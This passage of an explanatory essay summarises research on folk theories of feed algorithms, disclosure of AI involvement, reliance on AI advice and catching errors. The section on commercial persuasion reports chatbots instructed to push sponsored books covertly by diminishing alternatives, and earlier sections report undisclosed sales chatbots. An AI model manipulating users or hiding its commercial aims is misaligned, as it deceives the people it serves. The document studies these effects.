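People who saw the seams could develop theories about the feed on the spot, even if they had not known about the filter, and they made plans based on those theories. This is a real improvement over blaming a friend for her silence. But Facebook would not reveal how the feed worked, so the researchers could not check whether any theory was correct. The display may also have influenced the theories. The screen that sorted friends by visibility encourages explanations about friends, and several of the ten theories are of that kind.

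Telling people more about an algorithm doesn't necessarily make them agree with it. In *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems*, a dissertation that covers FeedVis and a similar tool for the review site Yelp, Eslamimehdiabadi (2019) gave people different amounts of information about how an algorithm filtered reviews. More information helped them understand its decisions but didn't change whether they agreed with them. This is encouraging for oversight, because an explanation that helps people object accurately is more useful than one that leads them to drop their objections. In *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*, Liu, Song and colleagues tested a feed with seams on 21 users of Mastodon, a social network that no single company runs. They found that the design can increase trust in the sorting, though this doesn't show that the sorting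 deserves more trust.

Because interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how common a theory is, researchers in Germany turned interviews with 30 internet users into 19 statements and put these to 331 others, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education. Theories about companies' economic interests, personal interactions, popularity and the sorting of users into categories were fairly widespread. A fifth theory, based on mistaken ideas about what algorithms can do, was not. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors instead of mechanisms, and used further surveys of about 1,500 people each to group the metaphors into theories of Facebook and Twitter. Asking for metaphors includes people who have a feeling about the feed but could not say what it ranks posts by.

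### Complaints about an algorithm

A theory also affects what people say when they object. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ordered by relevance. In *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz treat the report as false. They collected 102,827 tweets with the hashtag #RIPTwitter from the days after the report, coded about 10,000 by hand and trained a program to classify the rest. Of the hand-coded tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

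Only 23% of those tweets contained any theory of what the algorithm would do. Most of these theories were abstract, like "algorithms ruin everything", the complaint that gave the paper its title. About 31% named something the algorithm would favour, such as popular accounts, posts it considered relevant to the user, or whatever suited Twitter. People with these more specific theories also tended to make more specific complaints, for instance that live commentary on sport would stop making sense if tweets arrived out of order. A company can respond to a complaint like this much more easily than to an abstract one.

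The link partly follows from how the categories are defined, since a tweet that calls the change a cash grab already contains a theory about whose interests the algorithm serves. A single tweet also doesn't show everything its writer believes. Still, the episode is a useful counterpart to the Facebook interviews, because tens of thousands of people on Twitter protested against a change that, according to the paper, the company did not make. When people cannot see a system, they can suspect too much as well as notice too little.

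### When a wrong theory is good enough

People can get good results from a false theory. A 1986 study by Willett Kempton, described in Quartz, looked at how people think about thermostats. Some treat the thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to keep a set temperature, which is close to the truth. Others treat it like a tap and turn it up to let more heat out. In some cases, people with the tap theory used less energy. Similarly, DeVito and colleagues call the student's belief about hashtags "good enough" because the right friends saw the photos.

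To find out how accurate folk theories are, researchers need an algorithm whose rule they know. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, wrote or selected 25 of them. They argue that people can predict an algorithm's behaviour if, and only if, it has three properties:

- It is *available*, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind. The number of likes does, but the proportion of commas doesn't.
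- It is *compact*, so that people can hold the rule as a single idea. "Engagement" can cover likes, replies and views together. Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views, is hard to think of as one thing.
- It is *aligned*, so that a person who applies the idea gets the same answer as the algorithm. Two people may agree that a feed favours funny posts and still disagree about which posts are funny.

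On this account, the complexity of software does not affect how easy it is to predict. A large language model that ranks posts by how factual they sound should be easier to predict than a few lines of code that count commas.

Each of 1,250 participants saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of the algorithms, with highly ranked posts at the top and very low-ranked ones at the bottom. They then practised guessing which of two new posts the algorithm would put higher, and learned after each guess whether they were right. They got no feedback in the final test. People who had an algorithm with all three properties chose correctly 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the others and 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that was supposed to be predictable and at most 61.6% for every other algorithm.

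Some of this follows from the definitions. An algorithm counts as aligned if people's answers match its own, which is close to saying that people can predict it. The researchers also made several algorithms unaligned by adding random noise, which lowers everyone's score, however good their theory. People's failure to work out simple rules is more informative. Ranking by commas is consistent, yet hardly anyone worked it out. When people were stuck, they fell back on what they had come to expect from social media. Of those whose feed had nothing to do with engagement, 44% thought that it did.

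Only 133 participants, about 11%, formed a theory that largely or completely matched the real rule. All but eight of them had one of the five predictable algorithms. The paper reports that these 125 people were 61% of those groups, but with about 50 people in each group, they would be closer to half. Participants who got the rule exactly right correctly predicted 97.5% of the rankings, so a correct theory was easy to apply.

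Yet 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a theory that was mostly or entirely wrong. One woman put the shorter post first every time and was right in 87% of cases. Her algorithm used the ratio of likes, retweets and views described above, not length, but the shorter posts in that collection happened to do better on it.

Her theory was useful for prediction, but it might not have helped her promote a post of her own. Cutting a post from forty words to ten would move it up only if the change also affected its likes, retweets or views. The experiment did not test whether people could influence a ranking, and Popowski and colleagues list that as future work. They also point out that people who want to detect an algorithm's errors often need to know how it works inside. Someone browsing for entertainment needs to know only that the feed ranks popular posts higher and inappropriate ones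 lower, but someone who posts about past self-harm, hoping to find others in recovery, needs to know exactly what the system counts as inappropriate.

The participants had several advantages over people dealing with algorithms in real life. They saw the posts that the algorithm had ranked very low, as FeedVis users did, and during practice they found out when they were wrong. The algorithms also didn't change or adapt to the individual. A job applicant sees neither the other applications nor the ranking, and an unexplained rejection fits almost any theory she might have. Real users do have months to learn instead of twenty minutes, and "it shows me what I like" may be an easy theory to apply to a personalised feed, but the experiment didn't test whether these things help.

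### When a wrong theory does harm

How much damage a false theory does depends a good deal on whether the person who holds it finds out it is wrong. Another student in the 2018 interviews enjoyed tagging friends on Facebook and assumed that only the tagged friend would see the tag. Friends of friends saw it too, which caused some embarrassment, and one of the people tagged soon phoned to complain and explained the privacy settings. After that, the student tagged less, restricted who could see posts, and had less trouble.

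Other theories are wrong in ways that people cannot see. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier interviews in which some Facebook users wrongly believed that turning off personalised advertisements also stopped the company from tracking them. Such a belief can last for years because users get no sign that the tracking continues, and the adverts may look much the same either way. The belief is also comforting, which gives people less reason to check it.

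Suspicion can also be misdirected. In a 2019 Consumer Reports survey of 1,006 American adults, nearly half of those who owned a smartphone believed that it was recording their conversations. In a typical story, two people talk about buying a deep fryer, don't search for one, and see an advert for one the next day. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has denied that the company listens in for advertising. Someone who blames the microphone may turn it off but do nothing about the data collected on her browsing. The next well-timed advert will then look to her like proof that the microphone is still on.

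A correct theory about a hidden system can become wrong when the system changes. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) illustrates this with an invented example. A queer woman who has not come out to her intolerant family uses Facebook to keep in touch with them and with the local queer community. She works out that Facebook shows posts to people who seem interested in similar things, so she fills her queer posts with keywords that will keep them away from her relatives. This works well for a month, then stops working when Facebook changes something without telling her. The example introduces a seven-week study of 25 LGBTQ+ users of social platforms, for whom mistakes about an audience can lead to harassment or worse. Platform changes are hard to notice because they are often small and unannounced. A person who has tested her theory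 carefully might be slower to give it up, because she has come to trust it.

People also protect theories by making them vaguer. More than 50 participants in the ranking experiment added new factors after a wrong answer. One began with the time of posting, then added replies, retweets and likes, and thought political text might matter too. The participant didn't say how these factors combined, so almost any ranking would have fitted the theory. Facebook users who thought of the company as an all-seeing eye also had a theory that no result could count against. It can help someone decide whether to leave Facebook, but not what to change if they stay.

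### Whether acting on a theory brings control

When the Facebook researchers asked their 40 participants how they would change what they saw, people used only two of the ten theories, the personal engagement theory and the control panel theory, according to Quartz. That makes sense, because a user can like more of a friend's posts or change a setting, but cannot turn an old friend into a new one. Eight people could not think of any way to do what the researchers asked. When asked how she would get her cousin's story into her feed, one of them answered, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

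Eslami and colleagues report that knowing about the filter strengthened people's sense of control. Participants who switched to "Most Recent" probably did gain some control, since that setting sorts posts by time and anyone can check the times. It is much harder to tell whether liking posts more carefully had any effect, because the feed would have changed anyway.

People can feel in control of a system when they are not. In a 2018 study, Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider labelled "Popularity" and no further explanation. In one version, the slider only shuffled the posts. People who had this placebo slider rated their satisfaction about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people with no slider. When they came across posts that did not fit the setting, they readily found reasons why the posts fitted after all. One bleak conclusion is that a company could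 keep users content with buttons that do nothing, because users would come up with explanations that made the buttons seem to work.

The effect has not held up well. Hsu and colleagues, a team that included Vaccaro, ran a larger version with 762 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Each participant browsed a feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working popularity slider, and some had a placebo slider that shuffled the posts. Others had no setting, or had a button that only swapped the first two threads, which tested whether people just enjoy clicking. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two of the five groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between people with the working slider and people with a randomly ordered feed and no setting. Follow-up tests with 123 Twitter users browsing their own feeds also found only small differences.

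Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider may have been useful even though it didn't work as labeled. In the 2018 experiment, people saw only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up others. In the newer experiment, they could scroll through as many as they liked. If so, people in 2018 were partly responding to a real benefit and seem less gullible than they did before.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports a similar finding about choice in general. It covers 17 experiments with 10,825 people, some involving choices such as picking a lottery ticket when every ticket has the same chance. Being able to choose rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. When it seemed to do so without improving their chances, some participants had already believed that the identical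 options were different, and the illusion came from that belief, which choosing only let them act on.

Expectations may similarly explain what remained of the placebo effect. In the main experiment, only about 30% of the people offered a slider used it, and any extra satisfaction appeared only among them. People who expect a setting to work are more likely to use it and may then judge the feed more favorably. Hsu and colleagues consider this the best explanation, but they did not ask people what they expected because asking could have changed the answer. People also chose whether to use the slider, so users and non-users may have differed in ways the researchers' adjustments missed.

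For oversight, the comparison between the two sliders matters more than the size of the effect. The working slider made people an estimated 1.3 times as likely to report a strong sense of control, and the placebo 1.5 times, with margins of error too wide to tell the two apart. Every post in the experiment also displayed its number of likes, so a suspicious user could have set the slider to "popular" and checked whether it worked. Platforms seldom explain exactly what their controls do, and many give people much less information for checking them. A button such as "See less like this" alters the feed for an unknown length of time, and the person who pressed it never sees the feed she would otherwise have had.

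## How hidden AI changes what people rely on

Researchers call it reliance when people follow a program's advice, buy what it recommends or trust it to return a favour in a game. People sometimes do this without knowing that a program is involved. Reliance is appropriate when people accept a program's correct output and reject its incorrect output.

People can rely less on a system without relying on it any better. Suppose a program answers ten questions about money and gets eight right. Someone who follows all ten answers acts on two wrong ones. If she learns that the answers came from AI and follows only five, four of them right, she avoids one wrong answer but gives up four right ones, and 80% of the answers she follows are right, the same as before. To do better, she would have to work out which two answers were wrong. The next section covers how well people can do that.

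In the standard experiment, researchers give everyone the same advice or service and vary what they say about its source. They tell one group the truth and another group nothing. Sometimes they tell a third group something false, such as that a human expert wrote an AI's answer. False labels help separate the effect of believing that AI is involved from the effect of how AI writes or behaves. Results from the group told nothing are harder to interpret, because people still tend to assume something about the source.

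### A sales call and a bargaining game

In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), more than 6,200 customers received tightly structured sales calls from either human workers or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchase rates by almost 80%, which suggests that the disclosed chatbot sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker.

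Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a prejudice against machines, since the same chatbot sold very well when people took it for a person. But the chatbot was selling to a financial services company's customers, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), and purchase rates can't show whether a customer who cut the call short missed a useful product or avoided one she didn't need.

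Some customers learned about the chatbot only after the conversation, or after they had bought something. Later disclosure reduced sales less, but it is less useful to the customer. Disclosure also reduced sales less among people with prior experience of AI. Far more people have such experience now than in 2019, so a company that disclosed its chatbot today might well lose fewer sales.

An online experiment from the same year measured more clearly whether reliance benefited people. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. About half the participants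 played against a person and half against a learning algorithm called S++. Within each half, the researchers told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or an algorithm and told the others the opposite.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the algorithm and 41% with humans, whatever they believed about their partner. But they cooperated less when they thought their partner was a bot, and this included the 180 people whose partner was actually human. The difference was too small to detect in the first round, but it became clear in the second and third, even when the partner had just cooperated, and lasted through the 50th. Disclosure reduced cooperation with the algorithm by about ten percentage points, enough to eliminate its advantage over a human partner.

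The distrust may have been partly self-fulfilling. S++ adjusts how much it expects to earn, and the less it expects, the less it pursues mutual cooperation. Its expectations fell further with people who knew it was a bot. The researchers told another 190 participants beforehand that people tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human, but these participants behaved much like those who had not been told this.

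In this game, concealment made people rely more on a partner that was mostly worth relying on. People who cooperated more with the bot also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). An algorithm built to exploit cooperative players could have used the same concealment against them.

### Learning who deserves trust

Two of the researchers behind that game later helped run an experiment in which hidden bots did no better than humans at winning people's trust. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 975 people. In each round, a selector received ten points and could keep them or invest them with one of two candidates. If the selector invested, the points tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to give back. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question and read their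 replies.

In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bots returned 19.1 points on average and humans 11.4, so investing in a bot earned the selector about nine points and investing in a human little more than one. Bots could also be recognized by their longer replies, which averaged 120 characters against 48 for humans. In rounds that included a bot, a selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot 95% of the time.

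Selectors who didn't know which candidates were bots failed to notice that the bots were more generous. They attributed the bots' generosity to humans and the humans' lack of it to bots. They chose humans in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%, and kept their points in the rest. They picked the most profitable option 57% of the time, compared with 68% in groups without any bots, even though they had better partners available. That difference only just reached statistical significance.

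In the later studies, icons showed which candidates were bots. Selectors avoided the bots at first, but came to prefer them after learning how each kind of partner behaved. Accurate labels let selectors link each experience to the kind of partner responsible. Without them, every pleasant surprise improved their opinion of candidates in general. The same confusion would presumably have protected stingy bots, because selectors would have blamed the humans as well.

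The players in 2019 remained distrustful through all 50 rounds. One likely reason is that each had a single partner and nothing to compare it with, whereas Jiang and colleagues' selectors saw bots and humans side by side. The later bots were also much more generous than the humans. Selectors found out after every round what each candidate would have returned, but someone who takes advice about a pension may wait twenty years to find out whether it was good. Until then, a label on the advice would teach her very little.

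### What 440 results add up to

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*, combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. The experiments measured how consumers respond to AI, usually compared with a human doing the same job.

The average effect was small, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and a negative value here means that people responded less favourably to AI. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the human group would respond more favourably than the person from the AI group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

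The average effect is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14. The prediction interval is more useful to a company or regulator that wants to know what will happen in one new setting. It runs from −1.20 to 0.78, and the true effect in a new comparison of this kind should fall in that range 95 times out of 100. At the bottom of the range, the person from the human group would be more favourable in about 80% of pairs. At the top, the person from the AI group would be more favourable in about 71%. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third of settings would favour AI.

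People distrust AI on average, but that average is a poor predictor of how they will respond in any particular case. For example, *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* found, in a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment, that disclosing ChatGPT's involvement improved consumers' responses.

Responses to AI were most negative for transport (−0.80), legal matters and public safety (−0.45), and social welfare (−0.40), and much milder for business operations (−0.12). People objected to AI when it replaced an expert (−0.27) but not when it replaced a non-expert (0.01). Results published from 2015 to 2019 averaged −0.42, while those from 2020 onwards averaged −0.12. In the newer results, people judged AI to be about as competent as a human, but their behaviour still leaned slightly against it (−0.19).

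Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, but their breakdown only partly supports this. The effect was smaller where researchers measured behaviour (−0.14, compared with −0.23 elsewhere) but larger in field settings (−0.25, compared with −0.21 elsewhere). Only 21 of the 440 results came from the field, too few to make that second comparison reliable.

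In experiments that specified how well the AI performed, people reacted much more strongly against AI that was worse than the human (−0.53) than against AI that was equally good (−0.23). For AI that was better, the effect (−0.11) was too small to distinguish from zero. These cases make up only about 38% of the results, but they are the most relevant to appropriate reliance because they suggest that people adjust their reaction when they have some idea of how good a system is. People who don't know that a system is involved can't make that adjustment, even if they have read about its error rate.

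The meta-analysis does not directly measure the effect of hiding AI, because its experiments mostly compare AI that people know is AI with humans they know are human. As a rough estimate, it suggests that a company might usually gain little, but occasionally a great deal, if everyone mistook its AI for a person.

### Advice about health and money

Medical answers are a harder test because some are wrong and most readers can't tell. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), asked 300 people without medical training to evaluate answers to health questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers and a language model wrote the others, which physicians sorted into more and less accurate groups. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the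 doctors' and said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice, even when it could do harm.

Not knowing the source didn't protect these people from bad advice. This doesn't show that it made them more willing to follow bad advice, because they might have trusted the same fluent answers from an AI they knew about. To find out, researchers need to show people good and bad answers with and without a label that truthfully names the source, and see which answers they stop following when the label is present.

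In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (August 2026) wrote advice for eight situations in three styles: the neutral analysis typical of AI, the structured manner of a certified financial planner, and the chatty tone of an online forum. The facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation were the same in every style. Each of 285 American adults rated advice for four situations on ten scales. One group saw true labels, one saw false labels and one saw no labels.

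When the advice had no label, people still rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of the ten scales. The largest gap, 0.60 standard deviations, was in how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Part of what looks like prejudice against AI may therefore be a dislike of how it writes. A company that hid the source but kept the style would still get lower ratings because of the style.

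Kapadia and colleagues found that participants rated AI-style advice 0.42 standard deviations higher for fit and for overall quality when it was falsely labeled as coming from a planner or a forum than when it had no label. They found no comparable gain in trust or in willingness to follow the advice. Even the gain in fit is hard to attribute to the supposed human author, because a true label raised fit by almost as much (0.40). Because there were several comparisons on each of ten scales, one or two of these results could also be due to chance.

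An AI label may make people read more carefully, though the evidence is tentative. Participants noticed differences between the styles most when they believed the advice came from AI, and differences in quality and trust were less apparent when they believed it came from a planner. Kapadia and colleagues describe this pattern in their data but do not treat it as a test. Every version gave the same recommendation, so the pattern shows only sensitivity to style. Careful reading might help people catch bad advice, or it might only make them prefer well-presented advice.

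The sales calls and the prisoner's dilemma suggest that concealment often raises reliance on good and bad advice alike, because people who think the source is human drop a general suspicion of machines that applies to good output as much as bad. Where people have time to learn, as in the investment game, concealment can also leave them relying too little on the better source. None of this evidence shows that concealment raises reliance on bad advice more than on good.

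### People who hear nothing still guess

People in the investment game did not clearly distinguish between two kinds of partner. News readers, conversely, can suspect AI where there is none. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article from The Conversation about protests in California. Participants saw either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI picture, each with or without a line giving its source. They chose whether to receive the outlet's weekly newsletter, then answered whether the picture was AI-generated.

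| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photo, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photo, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture, labelled as AI | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half the people who saw the real photograph without a credit said that AI had made it, about the same share as for the unlabelled AI picture. The question allowed only yes or no, so many of these answers were probably guesses. Almost half the people who saw the AI picture with a label directly under it still said that AI had not made it.

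Demand for the newsletter barely differed between the four groups, but people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower. This held even for people who had seen the real photograph.

Adena and colleagues also write that AI pictures raise demand by about ten points when people fail to recognise them. This comparison includes only people who got the source wrong, so those who saw the AI picture thought it was real, and those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI. The ten-point gap is therefore also a gap between people who believed their picture was real and people who believed it was AI, and the pictures themselves need not have contributed to it.

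It is also uncertain whether the belief caused the lower demand. The researchers assigned the pictures at random but could not assign beliefs, and they asked about AI only after people had decided on the newsletter. Someone who found the article dull may have turned down the newsletter and then been more willing to call the picture fake. To address this, the researchers used the AI label, which they did assign at random, to estimate the effect of believing that AI was used when that belief was prompted by something other than a person's own opinions. That analysis supported the conclusion that the belief lowered people's opinion of the outlet. The estimated effect on newsletter demand was also negative, but too imprecise to be conclusive.

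Guesses about whether AI was used also have effects outside experiments. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* counted how often critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers accused the author of using AI. Of 863 reviews with one to three stars, 4.4% did so, but among reviews of books about generative AI, 13 of 37 (35%) did. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for bland writing, while others gave evidence, such as an author who seemed not to exist. The book with the most accusations still averaged 4.1 stars, so a buyer who looked only at the stars would have missed the accusations.

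Earlier work on the "Replicant Effect" found that people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed with human-made content. When nobody discloses AI use, people may suspect any item. Undisclosed AI can therefore make people trust human writers and photographers somewhat less, and those creators have no easy way to regain that trust.

But suspicion doesn't always change behaviour. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports a study in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that AI was making a partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure. This may not conflict with the newsletter results, where the average also hardly moved and differences appeared only when the researchers separated people by what they believed. Average behaviour can look normal even when some people trust a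 human too little and others trust a machine too much.

### A known chatbot with a hidden purpose

People can know they are talking to AI and still misjudge how far to rely on it. The office workers with Weiser's location badges knew about the badges but might not have known what else their employer used the data for. Similarly, shoppers can know that an assistant is AI without knowing that someone has paid for it to favour certain products.

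In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who read eBooks choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and someone who ignored the promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time.

The shop had five versions. One was an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books at the top without disclosing that they were sponsored. In the other four, participants talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The first chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third had the same instructions, but participants were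 warned that it would promote some products, and those products were labeled "Sponsored". The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
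| Persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book from about 27% to 61%. On those figures, the chatbot persuaded nearly half of the people who would otherwise have picked something else. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

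The chatbots almost always praised sponsored books, and they often tailored the pitch to the customer. They rarely made things up. They added caveats and warnings to unsponsored books or described them in a flat sentence or two, while sponsored books got about 67 more words each. Customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to diminish the alternatives. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. It does suggest why people missed them, since a shopper who looks out for a hard sell will be watching the praise rather than how the chatbot describes the other books.

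The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22% of those who met the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but they were usually right about the products, with 80% of their answers correct. Hidden persuasion lowered the share who noticed to about 15%. It also moved fewer people towards sponsored books than open persuasion did, because the models toned down their tactics, but it still sold far more of them than placement alone.

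The warning and the labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the reported margins of error, the true change could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of one, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. Even with the warning and labels, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book, and the group's detection score was only 35%. Some of them may have seen the labels without thinking of the promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that a label marks a product as sponsored without showing that the friendly argument for it is part of the advertisement.

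Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had only been going along with the chatbot should have taken the money more often. But most participants in every version preferred one dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so it seems safer to conclude that few of them cared much about the book they had chosen.

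The researchers then revealed which products were sponsored and let everyone choose again. Among people who had used the search page, the share who kept the book hardly changed. In the three persuasion versions it fell by about five points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept theirs. The books had not changed, so these people were reacting to how they had come to choose them. The fall was just as large among participants who had seen the warning and the labels, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they had not taken in while shopping.

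The experiment removed an ordinary safeguard by making participants agree not to look the books up elsewhere. A real customer can read independent reviews or try another shop, but she needs a reason to, and nearly four in five people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed nothing wrong.

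## Catching errors without knowing their source

A person can catch a mistake without knowing its source if they have something to check it against, like the patient who spotted the wrong allergy in her file. Catching an error is much harder when it looks as plausible as everything around it, like the two wrong answers among the ten about money. The person then has to choose what to check, and knowing the source can help.

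When a person types the references in a report, the likely mistakes are a misspelt name or a wrong year, and the cited article almost certainly exists. A language model can produce a perfectly spelt reference to an article that nobody wrote, so a reader who knows that a model was involved should first check whether the cited articles exist. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) notes that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers over filings in which AI had made up the citations. An opposing lawyer who looks up a case and can't find it has caught the error without knowing its source. If she suspects AI, she has a good reason to look up every other case in the filing too.

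The source also affects whether an error is likely to repeat, since a nurse's slip may be a one-off while a program's may not. (Some faults show only when someone compares many people's results, which a later section covers.)

### Software the pilots had not heard of

The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the best-known case of people struggling with an automated system they did not know was there. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training.

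In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew had never heard of the software, but they could tell that something was moving the tail's trim, so they switched off the motor that drives it and landed safely. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported instruments that disagreed but did not mention the nose-down movements or the switch that had stopped them. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft, fought the same fault without using the switch, and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

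Like the patient who has a wrong allergy removed from her file, the first crew corrected the output of a system they did not know existed, and the fault stayed in the aircraft. The captain might have written a fuller log entry if he had known there was software to report. This is a guess, but Indonesia's investigators listed both the incomplete log and the missing information about MCAS among the factors that contributed to the crash.

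Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air accident. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar fault and did switch off the trim motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the trim by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. This crew had better information than the Lion Air pilots but still could not recover in time.

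Pilots can also misread what a system is doing even when they know all about it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s, described how pilots lose track of which mode the automation is in, so that a familiar control does something they don't expect. In the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, the crew probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. Unlike the MAX pilots, the Airbus crew knew the system existed, but they had the wrong idea of its state, and epistemic access requires knowing both.

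Pilots differ from ordinary users in ways that limit the comparison. They train for years, have instruments, can follow a written procedure when the trim moves by itself, and feel the nose drop within seconds. Someone who reads a machine-written answer about her pension has none of these advantages, but she usually has time to look things up, and most of the errors she meets are not dangerous. The crashes are good evidence that even experts with working controls can fail because they lack knowledge, but poor evidence of how much a notice would help a layperson.

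### More accurate, or only more suspicious

Someone who learns that AI wrote a text may reject more false statements just because she now rejects more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two effects. Suppose that readers flag the posts they think are false. H is the share of false posts that they flag, and F is the share of true posts that they flag. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are then:

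d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reader who flags true and false posts at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many she flags. A positive c means she tends to let posts pass, and a negative c means she tends to flag them.

In an invented example, readers judge 100 false and 100 true posts, first without AI labels and then with them.

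| | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 60 | 75 |
| True posts flagged | 20 | 35 |
| Correct judgments out of 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.29 | −0.14 |

A platform could truthfully announce that its labels had helped readers catch 25% more false posts, even if readers were right exactly as often as before because they also flagged 15 more true posts. Their sensitivity would have hardly changed, while their bias would have moved from letting posts pass to flagging them.

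The result is worse when errors are rare. If only 20 of the 200 posts are false and readers flag the same shares of true and false posts as before, the labels help them catch three more false posts but make them reject 27 more true ones. That could still be worthwhile for posts about drug doses if doubtful readers ask a pharmacist. If they just stop believing what they read about medicines, they lose the good advice in those 27 posts.

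### Labels on posts and pictures

Real labels have done no better than the invented ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union the same 24 social media posts. Half the posts had an AI-made picture and half a human-made one, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, though the researchers warned them that some pictures might be AI-made. A second group saw a label on every AI-made picture. For the last group, a third of the posts were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

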